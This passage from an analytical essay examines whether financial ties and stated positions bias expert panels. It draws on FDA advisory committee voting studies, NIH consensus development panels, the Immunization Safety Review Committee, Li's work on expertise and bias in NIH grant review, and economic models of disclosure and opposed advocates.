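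When Lurie and colleagues separated the ties by company, the results were the reverse of what one would expect. Members with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely to support the drug (1.12 to 1.28), whereas members with ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, were 0.74 times as likely (0.39 to 1.39). The sponsor figure came from just 11 meetings and could easily be wrong. Lurie and colleagues also suggest that the FDA's screening may have removed the people with the strongest ties to sponsors, or that a tie to any drug company may indicate a generally friendly attitude to the industry.

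Interests may have mattered a great deal at a 2005 meeting where a committee voted on three painkillers of the same class as rofecoxib. People who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for people without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. A single meeting that became well known because the gap was so large is a poor guide to the average, but it does show that conflicted votes can decide a serious question about safety.

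### The FDA's reply

The FDA did not dispute the calculations, only their interpretation. In its view, a member with a tie to a competitor serves that interest by voting against the drug. If such members vote for the drug more often than their colleagues, they are voting against their own interests, and the fear of bias is misplaced.

The agency paid a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to extend the analysis. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added later drug meetings and meetings on vaccines and devices, for a total of 172 votes up to early 2008. The pattern was similar but weaker. The relative risk was 0.85 for members with ties to the sponsor (0.66 to 1.10) and 1.13 for those with ties to a competitor (0.98 to 1.29).

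A simulation assumed that conflicted members voted with the same probabilities as their colleagues at the same meeting. On that assumption, members with competitor ties would have cast about 82.5 votes in favour, and almost certainly no more than 93, but they cast 95.

When Ackerley and colleagues excluded the votes of members with conflicts of interest, 7 of 139 outcomes changed. Six of these changes created or broke a tied vote. The only complete reversal concerned FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, which a committee had supported by 9 votes to 6 for children aged one to four with no history of wheezing. Among non-unanimous votes, excluding members with links to the sponsor made the margin less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18, as one would expect if those links had no effect.

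The FDA's argument depends on the premise that a company loses when the committee supports a competitor's drug, which must often be true. But a company with a similar drug in development may gain if the committee accepts a modest standard of proof, and a consultant to one company may hope to work for its competitor next year. For members with such ties, the self-interested vote is hard to identify.

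The two studies also cannot be used to measure the effect of the largest interests, because the FDA had already excluded many of the people who held them. Ackerley and colleagues found that about 83% of the consulting ties they recorded were worth $10,000 or less. They treated small fees and large contracts as equal, and they counted members with ties to both the sponsor and a competitor in both groups. This could have hidden any effect of working only for the sponsor.

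### Ties to the sponsor alone

Genevieve Pham-Kanter separated the two groups. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 drug meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had ties with members who had none, and reported odds ratios:

- Members with financial interests only in the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour (p = 0.03).
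- Members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds (p = 0.48).
- Members who served on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds (p = 0.005).

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tie had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, the results for sponsor-only ties and for advisory boards are distinguishable from chance, but the result for divided ties is not. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), a press release from The Milbank Quarterly, which published the study, adds that members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it alone were also more likely to take its side. Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to side with the sponsor than members with no ties.

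An odds ratio is easy to mistake for a relative risk. The odds of a yes vote are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A member who is equally likely to vote either way has odds of 1. If she sits on the sponsor's advisory board, her odds become 4.97, and converting them back to a probability gives:

Probability of yes = 4.97 / (1 + 4.97) = 0.83

Her chance of voting yes has risen from 50% to 83%, so it has not quintupled. The same calculation for an odds ratio of 1.49 gives a rise from 50% to 60%. That is a relative risk of 1.20, which happens to equal the figure for committee reports in the Cochrane review. (The two are probably not independent, since the reviewers are likely to have drawn on some of the same FDA meetings.)

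A committee of twelve whose members are each equally likely to vote yes or no would cast six yes votes on average. If three of the twelve are advisory board members, each adds about a third of a vote, which raises the average to about seven. The chance of a majority in favour then rises from 39% to 62%, assuming the members vote independently.

The effect is small when the evidence is more one-sided. If each member would otherwise have only a 20% chance of voting yes, each of the three biased members has a 55% chance. The expected number of yes votes then rises from 2.4 to about 3.5, but the drug still has only a 2% chance of winning a majority. Three biased members therefore rarely change the result unless the vote would otherwise be close. Close votes are not the usual case, as 65 of the 139 votes that Ackerley and colleagues examined in this way were unanimous.

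Three in twelve is also a high number. At the median meeting in Pham-Kanter's data, about 13% of participants had any reported conflict, which would be one or two people in twelve, and most conflicts were of other kinds. The estimate of 4.97 is imprecise. The p-value implies an interval of roughly 1.6 to 15, so the true chance of a yes vote in the example could be anywhere from 62% to 94%.

Vote counts also don't capture persuasion. If an adviser to the sponsor convinces two colleagues during the discussion, their votes still count after hers is removed. Lurie's team and Ackerley's both checked whether committees with a higher share of conflicted members were more likely to support drugs, and neither found a statistically significant relationship. This makes a large effect of persuasion less likely, but the influence of a few members would be hard to detect in such data.

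### Whether mixed ties cancel out

Pham-Kanter found that experts who worked only for the sponsor tended to favour it, while those who also worked for its competitors showed no clear preference. This is encouraging for anyone who favours mixed-interest panels. Drawing on this finding in an interview with Relias Media, she said "Not all ties are alike" and warned that judging experts by a simple count of their ties would exclude some good experts along with the bad.

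The study provides good evidence that ties only to the sponsor are associated with favourable votes, but much weaker evidence that members with ties to both sides vote differently from those with sponsor-only ties. The figures for members with ties to both sides are compatible with odds ratios from about 0.8 to 1.8, a range that includes the 1.49 for members with sponsor-only ties.

If the difference is real, it may be because opposed interests cancel out within one person, or because an expert with five clients can risk displeasing one of them. Another possibility is that companies compete to hire the best experts, who would then have the most ties and perhaps the most independent opinions. The first explanation would support balancing interests, while the other two would support looking for experts who do not depend on anyone.

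Each member of Pham-Kanter's middle group had interests on both sides, whereas a mixed-interest panel usually seats one person who works for the sponsor next to another who works for someone else. The second person offsets the first only if she leans the other way. In the Milbank Quarterly study, members with ties to competitors showed no detectable bias, and in the two earlier studies they were, if anything, more favourable to the drug. A regulator who tried to balance the sponsor's consultant with a competitor's might end up with two people sympathetic to drug companies.

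The invented additive panel includes the manufacturer's consultant and someone who has campaigned against the additive. The FDA studies measure ties to drug companies, so they contain almost nobody like the campaigner. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, an early version of a study by the economists James Cooper and Joseph Golec, comes closest to covering such people. It found that links to advocacy groups were a better predictor of members' votes than financial ties were, with leanings both for and against approval. This suggests that an opposing lean can be large enough to matter, but it does not show how many campaigners would balance one consultant.

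### A result that changes with the definition

The published version of that study, Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), gives a reason for caution about all these numbers, because its result depended on how conflicts were measured. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's own narrow measure, but significantly less likely under a broader one. A member's level of expertise predicted votes better than either measure.

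The reversal in the effect's direction is more troubling than a change in its size would be. If financial ties simply bought votes, including weaker ties in the measure should have moved the effect towards zero, not reversed it. The broader measure may pick out a different sort of person, such as a busy researcher with many minor links to industry who has seen a lot of drugs fail. Whatever the reason, anyone who quotes a single figure for "the effect of conflicts" needs to say which conflicts they mean.

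In the most recent summary, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026) reviewed 18 studies covering meetings from 1997 to 2022. They call the evidence on members' votes mixed, and some of the studies found no significant association.

The evidence was much more consistent for public speakers, who may address a committee but not vote. About a quarter of speakers disclosed financial conflicts, and their odds of giving favourable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times those of other speakers. If other speakers had a 50% chance of testifying favourably, speakers with disclosed conflicts would have a 75% to 86% chance.

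Part of the gap between members and speakers probably comes from how they come to take part. The FDA picks members and screens them for conflicts, while speakers volunteer or are brought by a company. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting, and 32 testimonies from patient groups that acknowledged money from a company with something at stake. A company that pays for a patient's flight will choose one whom the drug has helped. That patient may well believe what she says, and would have said the same if she had paid for the flight herself.

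The patient representative and consumer representative on FDA committees fall between the two groups. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the agency has paid less attention to these representatives' links with organisations that drug companies fund.

### Companies choose whom they pay

The main objection to reading any of these studies as proof that money changes minds is that companies may hire experts who already agree with them. The patient with the free flight illustrates this objection.

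Selection alone can produce differences in voting as large as those researchers have reported. In a hypothetical pool of 100 potential committee members, fifty are optimistic about a new drug and would each vote for it with a probability of 80%. The other fifty are sceptical and would each vote for it with a probability of 40%. The drug's sponsor hires eight optimists and two sceptics as advisers, and its fees influence no one. The advisers would still vote yes 72% of the time, compared with about 59% for the other ninety specialists. The resulting odds ratio of 1.8 is higher than the 1.49 that Pham-Kanter reported for members with ties only to the sponsor.

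Selection would also explain why advisory boards stand out. A company invites people onto its board to help it develop a product, and an expert who thinks the product is hopeless is unlikely to be asked or to accept. If fees had no effect, selection would have to be very strong to produce an odds ratio of 4.97, but not to produce one of around 1.6, the lower end of the interval.

Money may not be the motive for committee members who own shares. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, found that committee meetings had weak or statistically insignificant effects on the share prices of the companies concerned. If a meeting barely changes the share price, a shareholder on the committee has little to gain from her vote. This argument does not extend to consultants and advisers, whose future fees depend on the company's goodwill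 rather than its share price.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by following the same people over time to see whether their votes change after they start or stop working for a company. The FDA comparisons described here are all between different groups of people, and adjusting for the drug or the meeting does not remove differences between the people in them.

A regulator choosing panel members may not need to know whether company fees make experts optimistic about risks or companies hire experts who are already optimistic. A panel full of company consultants would be skewed towards optimism either way. The cause matters more when the regulator chooses a remedy. Asking an expert to give up her fee would help if the fee had shaped her opinion. If she already held that opinion, giving up the fee would not change it and might make her look more neutral than she is.

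### A favourable vote is not a wrong one

All of these studies measure which way experts lean, but a regulator wants to know whether the experts are right. If a committee of uncommitted experts tends to be too cautious, a few members who lean towards approval could make its decisions more accurate. The gap between 93% and 56% could exist because the consultants who voted for the painkillers in 2005 were protecting their clients, or because they knew more about the drugs.

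In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), the study that Policy & Medicine described, Golec and Cooper also compared individual members' votes with the FDA's decisions and with share prices. Members with conflicts of interest were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with an FDA decision to approve a drug. This alone cannot show better judgement, because a member who always voted yes would never disagree with an approval. Measured against share prices, the two groups' votes were wrong equally often.

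Gaffney (2015) observed in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* that the researchers did not check which drugs later had to be recalled for safety reasons, which would have been a better test than either benchmark. The institute that published the study had a lawyer from the drug company Pfizer on its board, so readers concerned about sponsors' influence on committees might have the same concern about the study.

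In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara collected data on committee members' degrees, publications and research grants. Members with industry ties published more and won more grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The researchers then used a model to estimate each member's skill and any bias associated with financial ties. In the model, members with ties were more likely to vote for a drug and were also more skilled. Removing the ties changed the predicted votes only slightly. These estimates depend on assumptions about how members turn evidence into votes, but they suggest that excluding members with ties would lose skill as well as reduce bias.

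In 2007 Congress passed a law that limited the number of conflicted members on FDA committees, which provided something close to a test of excluding them. According to Cooper and Golec, members' average expertise then fell sharply and votes for approval went up. If conflicted members had been pushing committees towards approval, one would expect fewer approvals after they left. However, the drugs under review may also have improved after 2007, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule that out. Golec and Cooper had earlier raised the possibility that members with less expertise may misread the data and recommend drugs that are unsafe or do not work.

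## Panels of experts with no stated view

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran a Consensus Development Program from 1977 to 2013, in which panels wrote statements on disputed medical questions, such as whether Americans should eat less fat to prevent heart disease. By the late 1980s, NIH was excluding from these panels anyone who had a financial stake in the topic or had published an opinion on it. These rules went further than the limits Congress set on conflicts of interest on FDA committees.

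### A jury for medical questions

A panel had 12 to 16 members. According to an NIH leaflet, they could know the general area but must not have published on the topic or publicly stated an opinion about it. They included doctors, statisticians and people who run clinical trials, along with ethicists, economists or lawyers. Sharon Baratz's *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program* describes how staff searched the literature before each conference for anything a nominee had published on the topic. In the programme's last years, the rules in NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program* also excluded people with "career (research) interests" in the topic. On a panel about an additive, that rule would have excluded a publicly funded toxicologist whose research depends on the additive remaining under suspicion.

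Experts with strong opinions took part as speakers. A conference had about 21, of whom three presented a systematic review of the evidence. The other 18 had probably published on the topic, and NIH tried to include every side. Conferences went roughly as follows:

- Months ahead, a planning committee wrote four to six questions and nominated the speakers and panelists. The panelists divided up the questions and outlined how they might answer them. In later years they also received the systematic review about six weeks before the meeting.
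- For the first day and a half, the speakers presented their evidence in public and took questions from the panel and the audience.
- On the second afternoon and evening, the panel wrote its statement in private.
- On the third morning, the chair read the draft to the audience. The panel considered the comments, revised the draft and met the press.

NIH had also tried mixed-interest panels, with equal numbers of advocates on each side. Baratz reports that NIH stopped using them because their discussions were said to "degenerate into unconstructive debate". That was the impression of a former official of the office that ran the programme, who knew the panels well. Baratz cites no study comparing the conclusions of the two kinds of panel, and a panel that argues unpleasantly may still reach a better answer.

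The argument for a panel like NIH's has three premises:

1. An expert who has stated no position has no stake in the answer.
2. Intelligent outsiders can learn enough about the subject in the time available.
3. The people who choose and brief the panel do not steer it.

If all three are true, the panel's judgement should depend on the evidence and its members' skill in reading it. Otherwise, the panel may be biased or ignorant while appearing neutral.

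### Does an expert without a stated position have a stake?

NIH's literature search could not detect unstated opinions. A surgeon who had performed an operation for twenty years without writing about it would pass the search, but she would still not want to learn that the operation does not work.

Critics accused some NIH panels of bias. Baratz reports a complaint that one was "stacked in favor of the clinical status quo or NIH-supported recommendations". Another critic, Oliver, thought the 1984 panel on cholesterol was biased against cholesterol. These critics disagreed with the panels' conclusions, so their complaints are weak evidence of bias. But a panel could favor the status quo without anyone intending it, because doctors who have never published on a treatment have usually learned the standard opinion of it.

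The premise is more plausible if it is only that these experts have less to lose, though they may still have some stake. They have no published position to defend and, under the later rules, no research programme that depends on the answer, which gives them a real advantage over many of the speakers.

### Can outsiders learn enough?

Baratz says talks usually last 15 to 30 minutes, with half an hour of discussion for each hour of talks. At 20 minutes each, 21 talks take seven hours and the discussion another three and a half. Panelists also had weeks to read beforehand, but they had to write their statement by the next morning, and some drafting sessions ran into the early hours.

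In 1984 the panel on cholesterol recommended that all Americans over the age of two eat less fat and cholesterol. Its evidence included comparisons between populations and a trial that gave a cholesterol-lowering drug to men at high risk of heart disease. The men who took the drug had 19% fewer heart attacks and deaths from heart disease than the men who took a placebo, but deaths from all causes fell only slightly, and the difference could have been chance. Ahrens objected that the panel had stretched a result about a drug in high-risk men into advice about food for women and children. Specialists disagreed about this extrapolation too, and more knowledge of the subject might not have settled the disagreement.

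Another doubt about these panels is whether they have enough time to check the studies they use. Levitt and colleagues re-examined five of the papers that panelists had used at a 1985 conference on drug treatment after breast cancer surgery, and found problems in the statistics or in how the researchers had run the trials. Outsiders should be good at finding such problems, because a statistician with no background in breast cancer can still find a statistical error. If the panel missed them, lack of time is a likelier cause than lack of expertise in breast cancer.

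NIH's institute for child health allowed its panels much more time. They first met 12 to 18 months before the conference, wrote a draft report on the literature and sent it to interested organisations for comment. This cost considerably more per conference. Oliver suggested giving a small group of experts two years. Neither method requires panelists to have views, so the timetable may have caused much of what critics blamed on the panels.

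The timetable also affected how much disagreement reached the reader. The panel stayed in closed session until it had agreed on a draft. A panel could publish a minority opinion, but only two had done so by 1990, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Consensus Development at the NIH*. The panelists may have nearly always agreed, or they may have compromised because they were tired. If the twelve uncommitted experts on the additive panel gave answers between 20 and 40 and then published a statement that the risk was "moderate", the regulator would not learn how far apart their answers had been.

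### Who chose the questions?

The planning committee, made up of NIH staff, the panel's future chair and a few outside experts, wrote the questions, planned the programme, and nominated the speakers and the panel. In the late 1980s, a coordinator from the sponsoring NIH institute also set the terms of the literature search, including the keywords and how many years it covered. Someone with opinions could therefore select the literature for a panel that had none.

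Researchers who studied the programme found signs of this influence. Wortman and Vinokur examined 84 questions from 12 conferences and concluded that the questions tended to reflect the concerns of NIH staff. Only five of them dealt with economic, legal or ethical matters. Wortman and colleagues later reported that panelists and speakers came from a fairly narrow part of medicine and were often acquaintances of the staff.

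A conference on Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal childhood illness, shows how the choice of questions can affect a risk review. Doctors suspected that aspirin was a cause, but the planners left that question out because they thought science could not yet answer it. After members of the audience and some panelists objected, the panel added a brief section on aspirin. Within a year another federal agency, the Centers for Disease Control, issued a fairly definitive statement on the link. The planners may have judged the evidence honestly, but their decision nearly kept the panel from addressing the question parents had most reason to care about.

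Politics could also influence the choice of topic. In 1980 NIH specialists described liver transplantation as still largely experimental. According to Markle and Chubin, whose account Baratz relates, press coverage of sick children and pressure from Congress nevertheless led to a conference in 1983. Insurers were unlikely to pay for an experimental procedure but might pay for an established one, so a great deal of money depended on which of the two the panel called it. The conference barely discussed the money, but Markle and Chubin believed that it influenced the statement.

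The former official who had complained about unconstructive debate proposed a "separation of powers" among planners, speakers and panelists. NIH partly separated these roles by discouraging planners from speaking and later having outside centres prepare the systematic review. The programme's record supports the third premise least of the three, and choosing more neutral panelists would not strengthen it.

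### The Institute of Medicine's advice and the end of the programme

The Institute of Medicine reviewed the programme in 1990 at NIH's request. Its committee met for an evening and a day, then worked out its recommendations in later calls. NIH asked it not to examine how the programme spread its conclusions or whether they changed medical practice. The committee thought this scope was too narrow, so it also considered the programme's purpose, organisation and funding.

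In the Institute of Medicine's *Recommendations for Program Structure*, the committee advised NIH to set up an outside council to help choose topics. It also wanted NIH to address costs and ethics, with a second panel if necessary, and called for continuing research on how well the programme worked. If the budget did not grow, the committee said, NIH should hold fewer but better conferences. An outside council would have weakened NIH's control over topics, although the committee justified it mainly as a way to hear from doctors, insurers and the public.

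Evidence of the conferences' influence was mixed. RAND researchers studied what doctors knew and did after eight early conferences. One on caesarean sections reached them because it dealt with something they already considered a problem, but others were less successful. Much later, the NIH Office of Disease Prevention, assessing NIH's own programme, credited the conferences with a major influence on breast cancer screening, knee replacement and the use of steroids before premature birth. None of these assessments measured whether the panels' statements were correct.

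NIH held its last conference, on diabetes in pregnancy, in March 2013 and retired the programme that year, after it had produced more than 160 statements. The programme began when few organisations reviewed medical evidence. By 2013 many did, including Cochrane and the National Academies, and the NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *Consensus Development Program* gives this as the reason for closing it. NIH did not say that neutral panels had failed. It replaced the programme with one that looks for gaps in research.

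### The Immunization Safety Review Committee

The Institute of Medicine ran a panel of experts with no stated view from 2001 to 2004. NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which recommends vaccines to Americans, had asked it to examine claims that vaccines cause autism and other disorders. The institute excluded people who had financial ties to vaccine makers, had served on a major vaccine advisory committee, or had published or testified as experts on vaccine safety.

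The committee did not always find in favour of vaccines in its eight reports. It found that the evidence supported a causal link between the swine flu vaccine of 1976 and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. In 2001 it said there was too little evidence to decide whether thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, harmed children's development. By 2004 researchers had published more studies, and the committee concluded that the evidence favoured rejecting a causal link between autism and either thimerosal or the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

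Public health officials accepted this conclusion, but campaigners who blamed vaccines for autism did not. They objected that the CDC had sponsored a review of vaccines it recommended. They also publicised remarks from a closed meeting in January 2001, before the committee had reviewed the evidence, as proof that it had already made up its mind. Others complained that the committee relied on population studies, some by people who worked for organisations that make or recommend vaccines.

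Large studies since 2004 have also found no link with autism, so the committee appears to have been right. But most vaccine specialists had reached the same conclusion, so we cannot tell whether a panel of specialists would have done worse. Critics complained mainly about the sponsor and the briefing, which the exclusion rules did not cover. People who distrust whoever convened a panel may care little that its members had never published on the topic.

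### Measuring expertise and bias separately

Neither case shows how much knowledge a panel loses when it excludes the people closest to a subject. The economist Danielle Li estimated something similar for NIH research grants. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) reports in its published abstract that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The figures here come from a full draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013).

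Committees of working scientists score applications for NIH's largest type of grant. Suppose that a committee funds an application more readily when one of its members works in the same area as the applicant. This might be because that member favours her own field, or because she can see that the application is good. To separate the two, Li looked at whether the advantage depended on the application's quality. An invented example shows the idea, with each cell giving the chance of funding:

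| Reviewer | Weak application | Strong application |
|---|---|---|
| Works in another area | 10% | 30% |
| Same area, biased but no better informed | 15% | 35% |
| Same area, better informed but unbiased | 5% | 35% |
| Same area, both biased and better informed | 10% | 40% |

Bias raises both chances by the same amount, while expertise widens the gap between weak and strong. Li estimated both effects with an equation of this form, to which she added controls such as the applicant's past publications:

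Chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × related + d × related × quality

Here "related" counts the reviewers who work in the applicant's area, c measures bias and d measures expertise. (In the last term Li used only whether there was at least one such reviewer.)

Li needed a measure of quality that also worked for rejected applications. Applicants for these grants usually have substantial results already, and publish them whether or not they win. She therefore found articles by each applicant that matched the proposal's title and appeared within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. She counted how often other scientists later cited these articles.

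Li called a reviewer and an applicant related if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But reviewers, like everyone else, cite good scientists more, so she had to separate the reviewers' influence from the applicants' quality. Permanent committee members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary members, because they assess eight to ten applications per meeting in detail, rather than one or two. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Their proposals were of very similar quality, so a difference in their success probably came from the reviewers' influence.

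The data covered 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005, and committees funded about one in five in Li's main comparison. She found the following:

- Each additional related permanent member, with the total number of related reviewers held constant, raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points.
- About 0.5 points of this was bias. That is as much as an applicant would gain from an improvement in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly 75 citations.
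- For an applicant with no related permanent member, 100 extra citations raised the chance of funding by 0.67 points. With a related permanent member, they raised it by 1.09 points, so the committee was over 50% more sensitive to quality.

To find the net effect, Li recalculated each application's chance of funding without the influence of related permanent members, keeping the number of applications each committee funded the same. About 2,500 applications changed status. The projects funded in this simulation had 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations than those the committees actually chose, because the loss of expertise slightly outweighed the benefit of removing bias.

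The direction of the bias may vary. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded reviews in which reviewers closer to the applicant's subject gave harsher evaluations. Specialists may notice flaws that others miss, and a reviewer who does not know whose work she is reading cannot favour a colleague.

The choice of committee also mattered more than the presence of related reviewers. At the median committee in Li's data, a one-standard-deviation increase in quality made funding 6.3% more likely. Without the influence of related members, the figure fell to 4.7%. At the 75th-percentile committee it was 13.3%, and in the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to win funding. Individual reviewers can differ just as much. In a detailed simulation of NIH review described by UW–Madison,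 reviewers who scored the same proposals did not agree at all.

### From grants to risks

Li's central finding, that the same people tend to have both the inside knowledge and the bias, probably applies to risk reviews, so a rule that excludes them removes both. This is a serious objection to assuming that neutral panels must be more accurate. However, the size of the gain from including them depends on features of grant review that a risk review may lack.

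Grant committees rank many applications against one another, so if every member scores everything ten points too high, the same applications still win. A risk panel answers a single question, so a shared bias of ten points can turn an estimate of 30% into 20%. A bias common to a whole profession could therefore do little damage on the grant committees Li studied but a lot on an additive panel.

Li also studied a mild form of bias, mainly reviewers' preference for their own kind of research, because NIH already barred applicants' co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on their applications. She did not measure how payment from a manufacturer affects an expert's judgement. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), she cautions that in financial regulation the costs of bias may well exceed the benefits of expertise. Chemical regulation seems closer to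 financial regulation than to grant review, since companies have much to gain from a particular answer.

Citations are a reasonable measure of a grant's success but a poor measure of whether a risk judgement is correct. If a whole field shares a mistaken assumption, its members will cite research that shares it too. The consequences of error also differ, since a committee that funds a mediocre project wastes an average of $1.7 million, whereas a panel that calls a dangerous additive safe may cause deaths. An average gain of 2% to 3% would therefore not settle the question, even if risk panels showed exactly the same gain.

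Li's simulation leaves out some drawbacks of favouring insiders. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she worries that a field which favours insiders will discourage students from minorities or rural institutions. In a risk review, scientists who think a panel of insiders has already decided may not submit their evidence.

The most important difference is that a panel like NIH's can still draw on specialists' knowledge. Li's simulation removed the influence of related permanent members altogether, whereas NIH's panelists heard 18 committed experts before they wrote anything. But even Li's unrelated reviewers were scientists working near the applicant's field, and NIH's panelists may have been further from their topic. Her estimate could therefore be too high or too low for such a panel.

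Part of Li's theory describes this arrangement, with a committee that takes advice from a reviewer who is better informed but wants a particular result. Suppose projects are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and the committee should fund only those above 60. A reviewer with a bias of 5 recommends everything above 55. Her recommended projects average 77.5, so the committee should follow her advice, even though it will fund a few projects it should have rejected. If her bias is 50, she recommends everything above 10. The average is then only 55, so the committee should ignore her.

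The same reasoning applies to a panel listening to a manufacturer's toxicologist. When she says an additive is safe, the panel learns something only if she is willing to call others dangerous. Her data may still be valuable even if her opinion is not, because the panel can check it, whereas Li's committee cannot check a bare recommendation. But outsiders need time and technical skill to check data, and they need to know which speakers have reason to slant their conclusions.

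## Whether opposing interests correct one another

A manufacturer's toxicologist may leave out evidence when she addresses a panel. The case for a mixed-interest panel is that an opponent will supply what she omits. A campaigner against the additive has good reason to bring up the study the toxicologist skipped, and to pay for research that the manufacturer would never commission. The campaigner will also argue for a higher risk estimate. If this works, each side's bias does little lasting harm and the panel keeps the knowledge of both. Economists have worked out fairly precise conditions under which opposed parties disclose and gather more evidence. Arithmetic can mostly settle whether their biases cancel in the final estimate, but experiments are needed to find out whether they listen to each other.

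### Evidence that a party would rather hide

Suppose a manufacturer has measured the risk of its additive on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (severe). It can show the regulator the laboratory report or withhold it, but it cannot forge one. The regulator knows that the report exists and at first thinks all five levels are equally likely. The higher it thinks the risk is, the more tightly it will restrict the additive, so the manufacturer wants the regulator's estimate to be as low as possible.

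If silence told the regulator nothing, it would assume the average level, 3, whenever it saw no report. A manufacturer with a result of 1 or 2 would then publish, to bring the estimate down. But the regulator can work this out, and the reasoning continues:

- Since manufacturers with a 1 or a 2 publish, silence must mean 3, 4 or 5, and the regulator raises its estimate after silence to 4.
- A manufacturer with a 3 now does better by publishing. Silence then means 4 or 5, for an average of 4.5.
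- A manufacturer with a 4 therefore publishes too. Only a 5 is left, so keeping quiet gives away as much as the report would.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986) concluded in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that competition between parties may be unnecessary if the decision-maker reasons strategically and is well informed about the issue and about what each party wants.

Competition matters more when the regulator is naive. Suppose it infers nothing from silence and goes on assuming 3. The manufacturer will then publish a 1 or 2 but hide a 4 or 5. A campaigner with the same report will publish a 4 or 5, because it raises the regulator's estimate. Neither gains by publishing a 3, but the regulator already assumes 3, so it reaches the right answer at every level.

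This only works if the parties want different things. A second company that sells the additive would hide the same results as the first. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally protect a naive or poorly informed decision-maker, although it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The campaigner also needs access to the report, which she is unlikely to have if the company did the research privately.

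Even a regulator that reasons perfectly can fail if it does not know whether there is a report at all. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that full truth-telling breaks down when the listener cannot tell whether the speaker has the evidence. To see why, imagine ten manufacturers, of which five never measured the risk and the other five have one result at each level. Those with a 1, 2 or 3 publish. The two with a 4 and a 5 keep quiet, along with the five that have nothing to show. The regulator's best estimate for a silent company is then

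(5 × 3 + 4 + 5) / 7 ≈ 3.4

which is lower than either hidden result, so neither company has a reason to speak up. The regulator misses precisely the results it most needs. A rule that companies must register every study before starting it would probably help here more than another panel member would, since the regulator would then know which reports to ask for.

### Paying people to look

In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole argued that two people who each make the case for one side may gather more evidence than one neutral investigator. Their reasoning, which Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) set out in *Sequential Advocacy*, depends on how the decision-maker can reward the search for evidence.

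Suppose a regulator can tighten, relax or keep the limit on an additive. An investigator can search for evidence of harm, for evidence that the limit is needlessly strict, or for both. Each search costs £1,000 in effort and succeeds half the time. The regulator tightens the limit if only the first kind of evidence turns up and relaxes it if only the second kind does. If it gets both or neither, it keeps the limit as it is. It cannot see how hard anyone has worked, so it can only base an investigator's reward on the decision.

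The regulator could hire one investigator and promise her a bonus if the limit changes. Searching for evidence on one side gives her a 50% chance of the bonus. Searching on both sides also gives her a 50% chance, because she collects only when exactly one search succeeds, so the second search costs her £1,000 and gains her nothing. Once she has found evidence on one side, finding evidence on the other would lose her the bonus, because the limit would then stay the same. Paying her when the limit stays the same doesn't help either, because she could then earn the money by doing no work.

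Suppose the regulator hires two advocates and pays each of them only if the decision favours her side. If both search, each wins a quarter of the time, whereas an advocate who does not search never wins. A bonus of £4,000 is just large enough to make searching worthwhile. On average the regulator pays out £2,000, which is what the two searches cost.

The difficulty with the single investigator mostly disappears if the regulator can check her work. A systematic review with published search terms lets anyone see whether the reviewers looked for both kinds of evidence, and a salaried reviewer loses nothing when the findings conflict. The model also assumes that nobody forges or conceals evidence, which is a lot to expect of people whose pay depends on the decision. It seems to me a much better argument for having manufacturers and campaigners fund research than for giving either a vote on a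 panel.

Beniers and colleagues identified a further problem that arises when evidence comes in gradually. Once one advocate has found evidence of harm, the best the other can achieve is to keep the limit unchanged. If she earns nothing for that, she will stop looking just when the regulator needs opposing evidence. Beniers and colleagues therefore considered letting one side search first and setting the other side's reward after seeing what the first had found. Many European governments draw up budgets this way, with the spending ministries making their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Searching in turn makes the decision slower, or produces less evidence if there is a deadline.

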